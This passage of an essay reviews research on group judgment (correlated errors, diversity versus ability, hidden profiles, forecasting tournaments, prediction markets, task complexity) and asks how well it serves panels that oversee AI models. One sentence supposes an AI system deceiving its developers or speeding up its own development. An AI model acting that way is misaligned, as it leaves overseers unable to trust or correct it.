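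Bias is easier to fix than correlation in one respect. Bias recurs from question to question, so an organiser who has scored the same people many times, as forecasting tournaments do, can measure and subtract it. This doesn't work for a kind of question that has never had a known answer.

### Do diverse teams beat the best people?

Averaging is of little use to a group looking for a plan or a design, where one person's half-finished idea may be another's starting point. For such problems, Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a team chosen at random from a varied population did better than a team of the best individual performers. Their explanation was that in a large population the best performers resemble one another, so a team of them gets stuck in the same places.

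Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran the central computer simulation. Their "landscape" is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points stand for better answers. A simulated problem solver is a list of three step sizes between 1 and 12. It tries each step in turn, moves if the new point is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads upwards. A team works as a relay, with each member starting where the previous one stopped, until no member can find a higher point. Over 1,000 landscapes, teams of the nine best individuals reached an average height of 92.53, compared with 94.82 for teams of nine random individuals. The random team did better 97.6 percent of the time. On one landscape, all nine of the best individuals used the step sizes 4 and 12, so the team had few other step sizes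 to try.

Lawyers cited this result in a brief to the US Supreme Court, political theorists used it to defend democracy against rule by experts, and Yang and Sandberg cite it to support the claim that diverse non-experts can outperform a homogeneous group of experts.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, criticized both Hong and Page's simulation and the theorem they published with it. She found that the theorem was false as stated, because it needed an extra condition to rule out ties between answers, and that it was trivial once corrected. In her illustration, rolling a die selects one of six problem solvers, and the same solver can be selected repeatedly. If the die is rolled 50 times, the 50 solvers chosen will almost certainly include all six. If it is rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies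 of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that copies add nothing, that the best solver sometimes fails, and that for any imperfect answer, at least one of the six can improve it. These assumptions guarantee that the varied group wins, but the result gives employers no guidance on hiring because they can't choose multiple copies of the same applicant.

In the simulation, Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, as it does in many computer algorithms. Grim and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that the original measure compares lists position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. When they built teams to cover as many different step sizes as possible, those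 teams clearly beat random ones. They also cite published replies by Page and by Daniel Kuehn, and accept from these that the problem with ties is easy to fix and that Thompson's other points do little damage to the way political theorists use the result.

But Grim and colleagues found a different weakness. On random landscapes, doing well once doesn't predict doing well again, so the "best" individuals are merely lucky and don't resemble experts. Grim and colleagues then smoothed the landscapes by setting random heights only every few points and joining them with straight lines. The same individuals now tended to do well across landscapes, and teams of top performers narrowly beat random teams once the average spacing between the random heights exceeded about four points. In one typical comparison, they scored 0.760 to the random teams' 0.756. Random teams took the lead again when the available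 step sizes ranged up to about three times the spacing. In this model, teams of experts do better when skills carry over between problems and there are few methods to choose from.

Romaniega went further and proved an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity. It assumes that one member of the diverse team makes things worse in one situation and that the team can get stuck in a disagreement. These assumptions seem at least as tailored as the original ones. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when, which seems the fairest reading of the dispute. It is sound to argue that a team gets stuck where all its members get stuck, which is the equivalent of correlated errors in search problems, but this doesn't imply that non-experts beat experts.

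The model has a more basic limitation for overseers of AI. It assumes that all the problem solvers can see how good each solution is and agree on it, so the team always recognises an improvement. A regulator usually has no such measure, so the rest of a panel may be unable to tell an unusual member's good idea from a bad one.

### Facts that never reach the group

A group can also fail because its members don't tell each other what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks where the facts that every member holds favour a wrong answer, and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members.

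Suppose five officials are deciding whether to clear an AI model for release. All five know the same three reassuring facts, and each knows one worrying fact that the others don't. If the facts are equally important, each official has three reasons to release the model and one to wait, so all five would vote for release. But together they have five reasons to wait and three to release. Averaging their independent estimates wouldn't help, because every estimate would favor release. The officials have to share the facts behind their estimates.

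Groups tend to neglect information that only one member has. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which groups spent much more of their discussion on information everyone already had than on what only one member knew. These groups were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the complete information.

Han built an artificial version of the problem with language models in place of people, without assuming that the two share any psychology. The models had to identify one of 12 possible answers from 16 clue cards. A group of three models found the answer 26 percent of the time when each model saw two cards, and 96 percent of the time when each saw four. A group of four models that together saw every card exactly once found it 100 percent of the time. In a related comparison, a group of small models with a procedure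 for pooling and checking their clues beat a model roughly nine times larger by 58 percentage points. The larger model worked from the same cards without the procedure, and it could not infer a clue that had never reached it. The procedure could check every report against the card the reporter had seen, which a human panel often cannot do.

### What talking does to a crowd

Discussion can bring together facts that different people hold, but it also makes their errors more alike. Yang and Sandberg report that in experiments on social influence, some crowds became more accurate after people saw each other's answers and others became less accurate. They think the outcome depends on how many people rely on what others say, whether a few members refuse to change their minds, and who is connected to whom. In one set of experiments they cite, a committed minority of around 25 percent was enough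 to overturn a social convention, and a minority doesn't have to be right to have this effect.

The formula for correlated errors helps to explain the mixed results. If ten people's errors each have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the variance of their average is 28. Now suppose a discussion teaches everyone something and lowers each person's variance to 60, but also raises the correlation to 0.6. Every member is more accurate, but the variance of the average rises to about 38. If the correlation had risen only to 0.3, the variance of the average would have fallen to about 22. A group can therefore vote less accurately after a meeting, even though its members are right to feel better informed.

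The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is generally optimistic about deliberation because it gives each person more sources to draw on, but it warns of bad opinion leaders and of cascades, in which people adopt an opinion because others have. Slower communication may help. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites earlier work in which groups with fewer connections between members did better, especially on complex tasks, presumably because they did not all settle on the first decent answer. It may also help if members write down independent estimates before the meeting, so that the group can at least see afterwards how far the discussion moved them and ask why.

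### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Novel questions about AI break several of these assumptions at once, most obviously independence. Most people who judge the newest models, whether in ministries or think tanks, read the same developers' reports, benchmark scores and few outside evaluations, often with the same passages redacted. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of a hundred of their judgments is less accurate than the average of two judgments with unrelated errors. Their agreement then looks like strong confirmation, though it mostly reflects the same evidence.

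It is also unclear whether such judges are right more often than not. Yang and Sandberg note that global catastrophes are hard to predict because they are unprecedented or occur in areas with very little data. Few people have watched an AI system deceive its developers or speed up its own development, and nobody has a long record of predicting when one will. Without records, a group can't tell whether it resembles the 11 voters whose majority is right 75 percent of the time or the 11 whose majority is right 25 percent of the time. It also can't identify its expert or correct a shared bias. For example, METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt both underestimated Anthropic's acceleration, so averaging their expectations would have produced another underestimate.

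Majority votes can also miss rare dangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people often fail to recognise a very specific truth, such as a temperature rise of exactly 2.3 degrees, even when they would correctly reject most specific claims. If a panel had to say whether each new model had a particular, never-seen flaw, and one model in 100 had it, the members could answer "no" every time and be right in 99 cases. They would count as highly competent by Condorcet's standard, but they would unanimously clear the flawed model.

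The jury theorems apply only to questions that have a correct answer independent of how the group decides. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is such a question. But whether its medical benefits justify the risk depends partly on what people value, and if that question has no correct answer, a larger majority is not evidence of a better one.

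## How far group performance has been raised

The second premise requires a method that raises a group's judgment by a useful amount. Whether any method does this depends on what researchers compare the group with. Beating an average person working alone is fairly easy, beating the group's best member is harder, and improving on what a competent institution already does is probably harder still.

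### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding hidden scores that would account for such correlations. A single score, the "collective intelligence factor", accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the groups' results, and the next for only 18 percent. A second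 study of 152 groups gave almost the same figures.

The factor correlated at 0.52 with success at checkers, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher on it when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when the conversation wasn't dominated by a few people. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it. Riedl, Kim and colleagues later pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They found strong support for the factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. This sounds encouraging for improving committees, since changing how people work together is usually easier than replacing them.

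Other researchers doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that it explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that two features of the data had inflated the correlations. Some groups seemed to have made little effort, which would lower their scores on every task whatever their ability. The data also came in clusters, so the groups' results were not fully independent. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

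Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta raised a different objection, that the factor mostly measures how intelligent the members are. In their studies, according to *High-performing teams*, average individual IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups. In Woolley and colleagues' combined data, the correlation between members' average intelligence and the factor was 0.15, which means average intelligence accounted for about 2 percent of the differences. If Bates and Gupta are right, the main way to get a smarter group is to recruit smarter people.

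Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that the collective intelligence factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on tasks outside the test battery across 857 groups, so it explained about 7 percent of the variation. Members' average IQ was an even weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.06 in the smaller set of studies that measured it. Most of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least partly. The factor's supporters have since revised their account. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reported that a model with three factors under a general one fitted well. They identified the three as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

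Even if the factor is real, it shows only that some groups are consistently better than others, not how much any of them could improve. If a new procedure added 20 points to every group's score on every task, all the groups would improve a great deal, but the correlations between tasks and the 43 percent figure would not change. A strong factor could also appear when the best and worst groups differ by a trivial amount.

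The predictors of the factor have a similar limitation. Perhaps taking equal turns makes a group smarter, or perhaps people take equal turns when everyone has something useful to say. In the second case, a chair who enforced equal turns on a panel of one expert and four beginners would only reduce the expert's speaking time. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some groups to take equal turns. Woolley and colleagues thought it should be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than an individual's, but they left open whether, for example, better collaboration software would do so.

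### Groups compared with their own members

A more direct measure is to give people the same test alone and then as a group. An interacting group has a weak group advantage if it does better than the average person working alone on the same task, and a strong group advantage if it does better than the best of an equal number of people working alone.

*Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* (Curşeu, Meslec and colleagues, 2015) tested 38 groups of Dutch students on ten problems designed to trigger common reasoning errors, such as choosing differently when the same options are reworded. The students averaged 3.89 correct answers alone and 4.84 in groups, an increase of about 24 percent. But 13 of the groups did worse than their average member, and only 7 did better than their best member.

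Groups did much better by the same kind of comparison on a different task. Meslec, Aggarwal and Curseu (2016), in *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, asked 30 student groups to name the mental state shown in each of 36 photographs of people's eyes. The average member got 22.84 right, the best member 25.29 and the group 29.25, so groups got about four more right than their best member on average.

Both experiments probably overstate the benefit of group discussion somewhat, because the members had already answered the same questions alone, and a person who tried twice might also have improved. The Dutch reasoning test also has an error in the other direction. Scores on its ten items were not very consistent with one another, so the "best" member of a group was partly the luckiest, which made that member's score harder for the group to beat. Both experiments measured what happens when students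 simply talk, and neither tested a method of improving group performance.

### Scoring a forecast

The largest test of methods for improving group judgment began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others ran from the University of Pennsylvania. The project recruited thousands of people and randomly assigned most of them to different conditions, so it could test the parts of its method separately.

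*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. The first year began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, and 83 percent were men. Over the two years, participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could change their forecasts at any time. The project paid them a small fixed sum regardless of accuracy, so the main reward for being right was a place on a public leaderboard.

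The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. Suppose someone gave a 90 percent chance that Berlusconi would leave in time, and therefore a 10 percent chance that he would not. An outcome that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Since Berlusconi did leave, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If he had stayed, it would have been (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.5. (Some researchers count only one of the two squared gaps, which halves all these numbers.)

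The score rewards honesty. If you believe an event has a 70 percent chance, you can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70 percent, but a worse score of 0.50 by exaggerating to 90 percent, or 0.60 by claiming certainty. It also rewards being right early, because the tournament averaged the score over every day a question was open. If the event happened, a person who said 60 percent for the first half of that period and 90 percent for the second would score 0.17, the average of 0.32 and 0.02.

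### Training, teams and top performers

In the first year, the project randomly gave people one of two short courses or no training. It also assigned them to work alone, work alone but see others' forecasts, join a team of up to 25, or trade in a prediction market. The more successful course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average their estimates when they had several, and watch for overconfidence. Team members could share news and criticise each other's reasoning on a website. They were given extra instruction in how to do this well, so the effect of teams includes the effect of that instruction.

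In the second year, the project put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, roughly the top 2 percent, into five elite teams and called the members superforecasters. The term now usually means someone selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The table gives the average Brier scores that Mellers and colleagues reported for the second year, grouped by when in a question's life people made the forecast.

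| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8 percent. Compared with untrained individuals, untrained teams scored 18 percent lower, trained teams 28 percent lower, and superforecasters 51 percent lower. On a yes-or-no question, a person would get the untrained individuals' score of 0.39 by giving about 56 percent to the outcome that happens, the trained teams' 0.28 by giving it 63 percent, and the superforecasters' 0.19 by giving it 69 percent.

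Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11 percent over the control group in each of the tournament's four years, a longer-lasting effect than one might expect from so short a course. They thought longer courses would do more, which is plausible.

The gain from teams depended partly on how people used them. Members of teams that exchanged more comments tended to be more accurate. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* reports that cooperative teams, and teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities, did better. Here too the direction of cause is uncertain, because keen and capable people probably write more comments.

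Selecting people and improving them both mattered, and the second-year scores let us roughly divide the gain between them. In the middle weeks, superforecasters scored 0.20 lower than untrained individuals. Training ordinary participants and putting them in teams accounts for 0.11 of this difference, or slightly more than half. The other 0.09 came from selecting the best people and then treating them differently, and the experiment can't separate those two effects.

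There is good evidence that talent accounts for a large part of that 0.09. The scores of the top 2 percent did not drift back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if these forecasters had merely been lucky in the first. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and that people with greater cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness did better. But the superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The title and the company of other enthusiasts may have encouraged some of that effort. Mellers and colleagues concluded in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.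 A cleaner test would leave a random half of the top performers working alone and without the title.

Superforecasters were better mainly at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, a skill statisticians call resolution. This differs from calibration, which means that events a person rates as 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Someone who gave every coup attempt the historical average chance of success would be well calibrated but could not tell which attempts were more likely to succeed. Participants were fairly well calibrated overall, except when they claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100 percent made early in a question's forecasting period were right only about 70 percent of the time.

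Better forecasters can still do worse on a rare, important event. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at roughly 20 percent, in line with history, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Events with a 15 percent chance should happen sometimes, so this result isn't evidence that training failed. But an overseer can't judge a forecasting method by whether it gave warning of one disaster.

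### Combining the forecasts

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute about 10 percent of improvement to training, about 10 percent to working in teams or markets rather than alone, and a further 35 percent, the largest separate gain, to replacing a plain average of the forecasts with a better formula. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly another 10 percent of the project's lead over rival research programmes.

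The formula gave more weight to some forecasters than to others and less weight to old forecasts. It also pushed the combined forecast away from 50 percent, a step called extremizing. Suppose ten people each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each says 70 percent. Each is right to be cautious with only one piece of evidence, but someone who had all ten would be more confident. One way to allow for this is to square the odds. Odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 84 percent. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.18 to about 0.05.

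But if the ten people had all read the same report, their agreement would add no evidence, and the right answer would still be 70 percent. Extremizing would make the group overconfident, and its score if the event didn't happen would worsen from 0.98 to about 1.43. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and the way to find it is to try different amounts on past questions. The members of a panel judging a new AI model usually share most of their evidence and have few past questions to test on, so the panel would probably gain much less from this formula than the tournament did.

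With everything combined, the project's best method was 60 percent more accurate than the plain average of untrained people working alone, and it was on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. If the gains from training, working together and the better formula simply multiply, they reduce the error to roughly 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65, or about 53 percent of its original size. The superforecasters are the most likely source of the further cut of about a quarter needed to bring the error down to 40 percent. The project was also about 40 percent more accurate than the other competing teams, a more demanding comparison because those teams were trying to win too.

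### Did teams and training make people better forecasters?

The results are disputed because participants could choose which questions to answer and when. Someone could look skilled by choosing familiar topics and waiting until the outcome was nearly settled. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, used a statistical model to separate forecasting ability from these choices. In their analysis, the effects of teams and training on ability mostly shrank or disappeared, and some reversed.

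Mellers and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They scored people relative to others on the same question, which allows for some questions being easier, and they checked that the gains remained after accounting for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing which questions to answer and when to answer them are themselves skills that accurate forecasters need. She proposes a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions within the same period.

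Her argument is reasonable for a tournament or for an investor, who can ignore a company that is too hard to understand. It is weaker for a regulator, who can't decline to review a difficult model or wait until attackers have shown what it can do. Later versions of the project's training even encouraged people to select questions where they had an advantage, according to Chang and colleagues. The dispute leaves uncertain how much of the gain remains when the questions and the deadline are fixed, which is the part that matters for AI oversight.

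The second-year gains were also smaller in early forecasts. Trained teams scored 38 percent lower than untrained individuals in a question's last week, but only 13 percent lower in its first week. Superforecasters kept more of their advantage, scoring 46 percent lower in the first week. Selection therefore looks like the safer choice for decisions that have to be made early, though superforecasters also chose their questions.

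### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, a contract might cost 30 cents and pay one dollar if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance will expect to profit from buying the contract, and the purchase pushes the price up. People willing to risk more money therefore influence the price more. Yang and Sandberg cite an experiment in which such a market predicted rates of epidemic disease better than extrapolation from past trends. They also mention the theoretical argument that attempts to manipulate a price can make it more accurate, because they give well-informed traders more money to win.

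The Good Judgment Project ran markets alongside its forecasting polls, in which people state probabilities and receive a score. Tetlock and colleagues report that markets and collaborative teams improved accuracy by roughly equal amounts compared with people working alone. An institution can therefore choose between them mostly on practical grounds. Markets need enough traders and face restrictions under gambling laws in many countries. Traders also dislike tying up money for years, which is a problem for questions about the long-term effects of AI. Nobody could collect winnings after a sufficiently severe catastrophe, so the market price would be a poor measure of that risk. Polls also let people explain their forecasts, and a regulator defending a decision in court will need reasons.

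### Discussion in small groups

Discussion can make people's errors more alike, but organisers can limit this by keeping groups separate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's initial answers, even when it included only four groups.

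Averaging thousands of answers cancels most individual errors and leaves the shared ones, so the discussions must have corrected mistakes that most of the audience shared. Perhaps someone in each group knew the height of another building, or worked the answer out from the number of storeys. Because the groups did not talk to one another, a persuasive but mistaken person could mislead only the other four people in their group.

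A ministry could adopt this method immediately and at little cost by splitting a panel of 20 into four groups and averaging their conclusions, instead of holding one meeting. It is less clear whether the ministry would see the same gain, because someone in the discussion has to be able to correct the shared mistake and the others have to recognise the correction. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) offers some evidence from people closer to the regulator's position, citing earlier work in which structured discussion improved the forecasts of teams of human experts.

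### What the gains would mean for an institution

None of these experiments compared a method with what a competent institution already does. The Good Judgment Project's control group consisted of untrained volunteers working alone, whereas an intelligence agency or a regulator already employs trained people who work together. Such an institution might already have some of the 60 percent gain. It is less likely to have scored its staff's forecasts for years and weighted them by each person's record, so it would probably gain the most from doing that.

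The usual standard of expert judgment appears to be low. In a 2005 study by Tetlock, 284 experts made about 29,000 political predictions and struggled to beat simple statistical models. But Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study gave the experts little reason to do their best. Specialists are also likely to do better in fields with faster feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. An institution that already consults good specialists might therefore gain little accuracy by replacing them with superforecasters. It could still gain accuracy by averaging the two groups' forecasts, if the groups make different mistakes.

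A lower Brier score also doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally better decisions. If a regulator would delay any model with more than a 5 percent chance of enabling a serious attack, correcting an estimate from 4 to 6 percent changes the decision, but correcting it from 8 to 15 percent does not. So halving the Brier score, as superforecasters roughly did, might prevent more or fewer than half of the wrong decisions. The second premise is well supported for forecasts that resolve within months, compared with untrained people or a plain average. For an institution that already works well, it is still a reasonable guess.

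| Method | Baseline | Size of gain | Kind of question | Shown in a working institution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of under an hour | No training | 6–11% better Brier score | World events, mostly within months | No, online tournament |
| Working in teams | Working alone | About 10% overall; 18% in the middle weeks of year 2; disputed | World events | No, online tournament |
| Prediction markets | Working alone | Roughly the same as teams | World events | No, online tournament |
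| Elite teams of top performers | Trained ordinary teams | 32% in the middle weeks of year 2 | World events | No, online tournament |
| Weighting and extremizing | Plain average | 35% | World events | No, online tournament |
| All of the project's methods | Plain average of untrained people working alone | 60% | World events | No, online tournament |
| Selecting superforecasters | Domain experts | About none | Near-term questions on global risks | No, forecasting tournament |
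| Ordinary group discussion | Average member | 24% more correct answers | Reasoning problems | No, university class |
| Ordinary group discussion | Best member | 16% more correct answers | Reading emotions | No, university class |
| Averaging small groups' conclusions | Average of the whole crowd | Four groups beat thousands of individuals | General knowledge | No, live audience |

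## How group gains change as tasks get harder

The third premise is that the gains from group judgment persist on the hard questions that overseers of AI must answer. Researchers have mostly measured those gains on general knowledge, reasoning puzzles and forecasts that resolve within months. Whether the gains carry over to harder questions depends on what makes those questions hard.

A task may be harder because it has more parts that depend on one another, its answer is harder to check, its outcome lies further in the future, or it takes more expert knowledge. These don't always go together. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors is extremely hard, but a computer can check the answer instantly by multiplying. Anyone can guess which country will be richest in 2100, but nobody can check the guess until then.

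### More parts to fit together

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of parts in a task while keeping its other features the same. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and participants tried to maximize the total value without breaking rules about who could share a room or live next door to whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The rules make the parts interdependent, since moving one student to a better room may force another out. The researchers ranked the versions by how long a computer program took to find the best assignment.

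All 1,200 participants first did five of these tasks alone so the researchers could measure each person's ability. For a second round, the researchers randomly assigned 828 of them to work alone or in groups of three. Group members could type messages to each other and move different students at the same time. The researchers compared each group with sets of three people assigned to work alone. From each set, they used the results of either a random member or the member with the best first-round score, speed or efficiency.

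At every level of complexity, groups' solutions scored higher than those of a random individual but slightly lower than those of the person with the best record for score. Groups' relative speed, however, depended on complexity. On the harder tasks, they finished sooner than either the random individual or the best scorer, and on the hardest they were as fast as the person with the best record for speed. Efficiency (score divided by time) changed the most. Groups were considerably less efficient than the selected individuals on simple tasks, but more efficient than even the most efficient individual on the hardest.

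The finding that groups do better on complex tasks is mostly about time. Between the easiest and hardest tasks, average scores fell only from about 95 to 85 percent of the maximum, while the average time tripled from two minutes to six. A group that scored 84 percent in five minutes would count as more efficient than a person who scored 88 percent in six, at 16.8 points a minute to 14.7, although the group's solution is worse. That may be the right measure for someone distributing blankets after an earthquake, but a regulator with 30 days to review an AI model would usually prefer a better answer on day 30 to a slightly worse one on day 25. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, similarly advises managers in Knowledge at Wharton's *Are Teams Better Than Individuals at Getting Work Done?* to choose differently depending on whether they need the best possible result or a nearly as good one quickly.

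On the hardest tasks, groups reached their best solution sooner than individuals did, perhaps because they divided up the work. But at every level of complexity, groups spent longer trying alternatives after finding their best solution, and longer agreeing to submit one. This extra time stayed roughly constant while the time saved grew with complexity, which helps explain why groups had a net advantage only once a task was complex enough.

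About 14 percent of the time, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6 percent for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving a group's best solution automatically and appointing a leader who can end the discussion. A review panel could easily adopt both. Neither change would have put the groups ahead on quality, because even the best solutions they found, submitted or not, were no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals. This puzzled the researchers, since the groups had tried more solutions and more varied ones.

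A smaller study of the same kind of task got the opposite result. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) let group members see and talk to each other online instead of only typing. Collaboration raised scores on easy tasks and lowered them on hard ones. The researchers planned for 152 participants but tested only 86, one of whom didn't finish, and each group condition had just 21 people, in seven groups of three. Their hard version, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, was also much simpler than the hardest one in the earlier experiment, so it may not have been hard enough for working together to help more than it hurt. That wouldn't explain why groups did better on the easy tasks. Seven groups are too few to overturn a result from 196 groups, but the difference between typing and talking deserves a larger test because members of real panels talk to each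 other.

### Twenty tasks instead of one

A task about dormitory rooms is a narrow basis for conclusions about regulators. In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with 102 tasks from published experiments and had people rate them on features such as how much creativity they need and whether they have an objectively correct answer. They then picked 20 varied tasks, built an easy, a medium and a hard version of each, and randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in threes or in sixes. This gave 180 combinations of task, complexity and group size, 120 of which involved groups.

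Groups did better than an average individual in 93 percent of those 120 conditions, but better than the best individual in only 26 percent. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 percent better. Complexity had no consistent effect. The groups' advantage over an average individual grew with complexity on room assignment, as it had before, but shrank on Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up. Talking probably doesn't help players hit targets, and a busier game leaves less time to talk.

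The "best individual" here is whoever did best on the task, while Almaatouq and colleagues chose people by their earlier records. A manager can't know beforehand who will do best, so the 26 percent figure comes from a very demanding comparison. An agency that has never scored its analysts would usually be right to prefer a group to one analyst chosen without that information. An agency with good records may do better to give the job to its best analyst.

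A group also takes more labour than one person. In a task where people listed ways to categorise foods, groups of three produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But three people each working at that individual's level would have produced up to three times as many ideas as the individual, if none of their ideas overlapped.

### Recognising the right answer

The best predictor of group advantage was demonstrable correctness, the degree to which a member who proposes the right answer can show the others that it is right. It is high for anagrams, because everyone can see at once that the letters of "listen" also spell "silent". In the experiment, groups had one of their largest advantages in unscrambling words and one of their smallest in moral reasoning.

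When people can recognise a right answer, a group needs only one member to find it. Suppose each of five people independently has a 30 percent chance of finding the answer. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the group succeeds about 83 percent of the time. Now suppose they can't check the answer, so they vote, and everyone who is wrong votes for the same wrong answer. The group then needs at least three people to be right, which happens only about 16 percent of the time. The table shows how the two cases diverge as the answer gets harder to find.

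| Chance that one person finds the answer | Five people who can recognise it | Five people who can only vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 10% | 41% | 1% |

On the hardest question in the table, a group that can check answers is about four times as likely to succeed as one person, while a group that can only vote is less than an eighth as likely. Harder questions can therefore make groups more or less useful, depending on whether members can recognise a right answer.

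The calculation also suggests why groups so rarely beat their best member. If five people can all recognise a right answer, the group succeeds whenever at least one of them finds it, which is exactly as often as the best of five people working alone would succeed. To do better, they have to combine partial results. They can do this when making words from a set of letters, because each member adds words and the others can see that they are real. Hu and colleagues found that groups beat the best individual on this task but not on writing advertisements, which needs about as much creativity. They suggest that groups got caught up in discussing whether an advertisement was appealing, which nobody could settle immediately.

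Uncertainty about correctness was one of the strongest predictors of smaller group gains. Raters judged whether people doing a task would be unsure that their method or solution would work. Tasks with high uncertainty have many plausible answers, so members can't tell which proposals to keep, and a confident speaker may persuade them to accept a bad one. Hu and colleagues also suspect that groups make this worse by spending their discussion on facts that everyone already knows.

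These predictors come from a statistical model that the researchers fitted to 15 tasks and tested on the other five. The model predicted group advantage better than a standard classification of tasks did, but five tasks are a small test. The researchers also didn't vary the tasks' features one at a time, so something else about word puzzles could explain part of the result.

Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, came closer to isolating the effect by choosing two types of problem that are similarly hard to solve, but one is easier to check. The difference is like that between checking a completed sudoku row by row and checking that a chess move wins, which requires working through the opponent's replies. Participants were significantly better at telling right from wrong solutions when the problems were easier to check. The researchers also warn that enlarging a group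 can make its decisions worse, as in the jury theorem when most voters are wrong.

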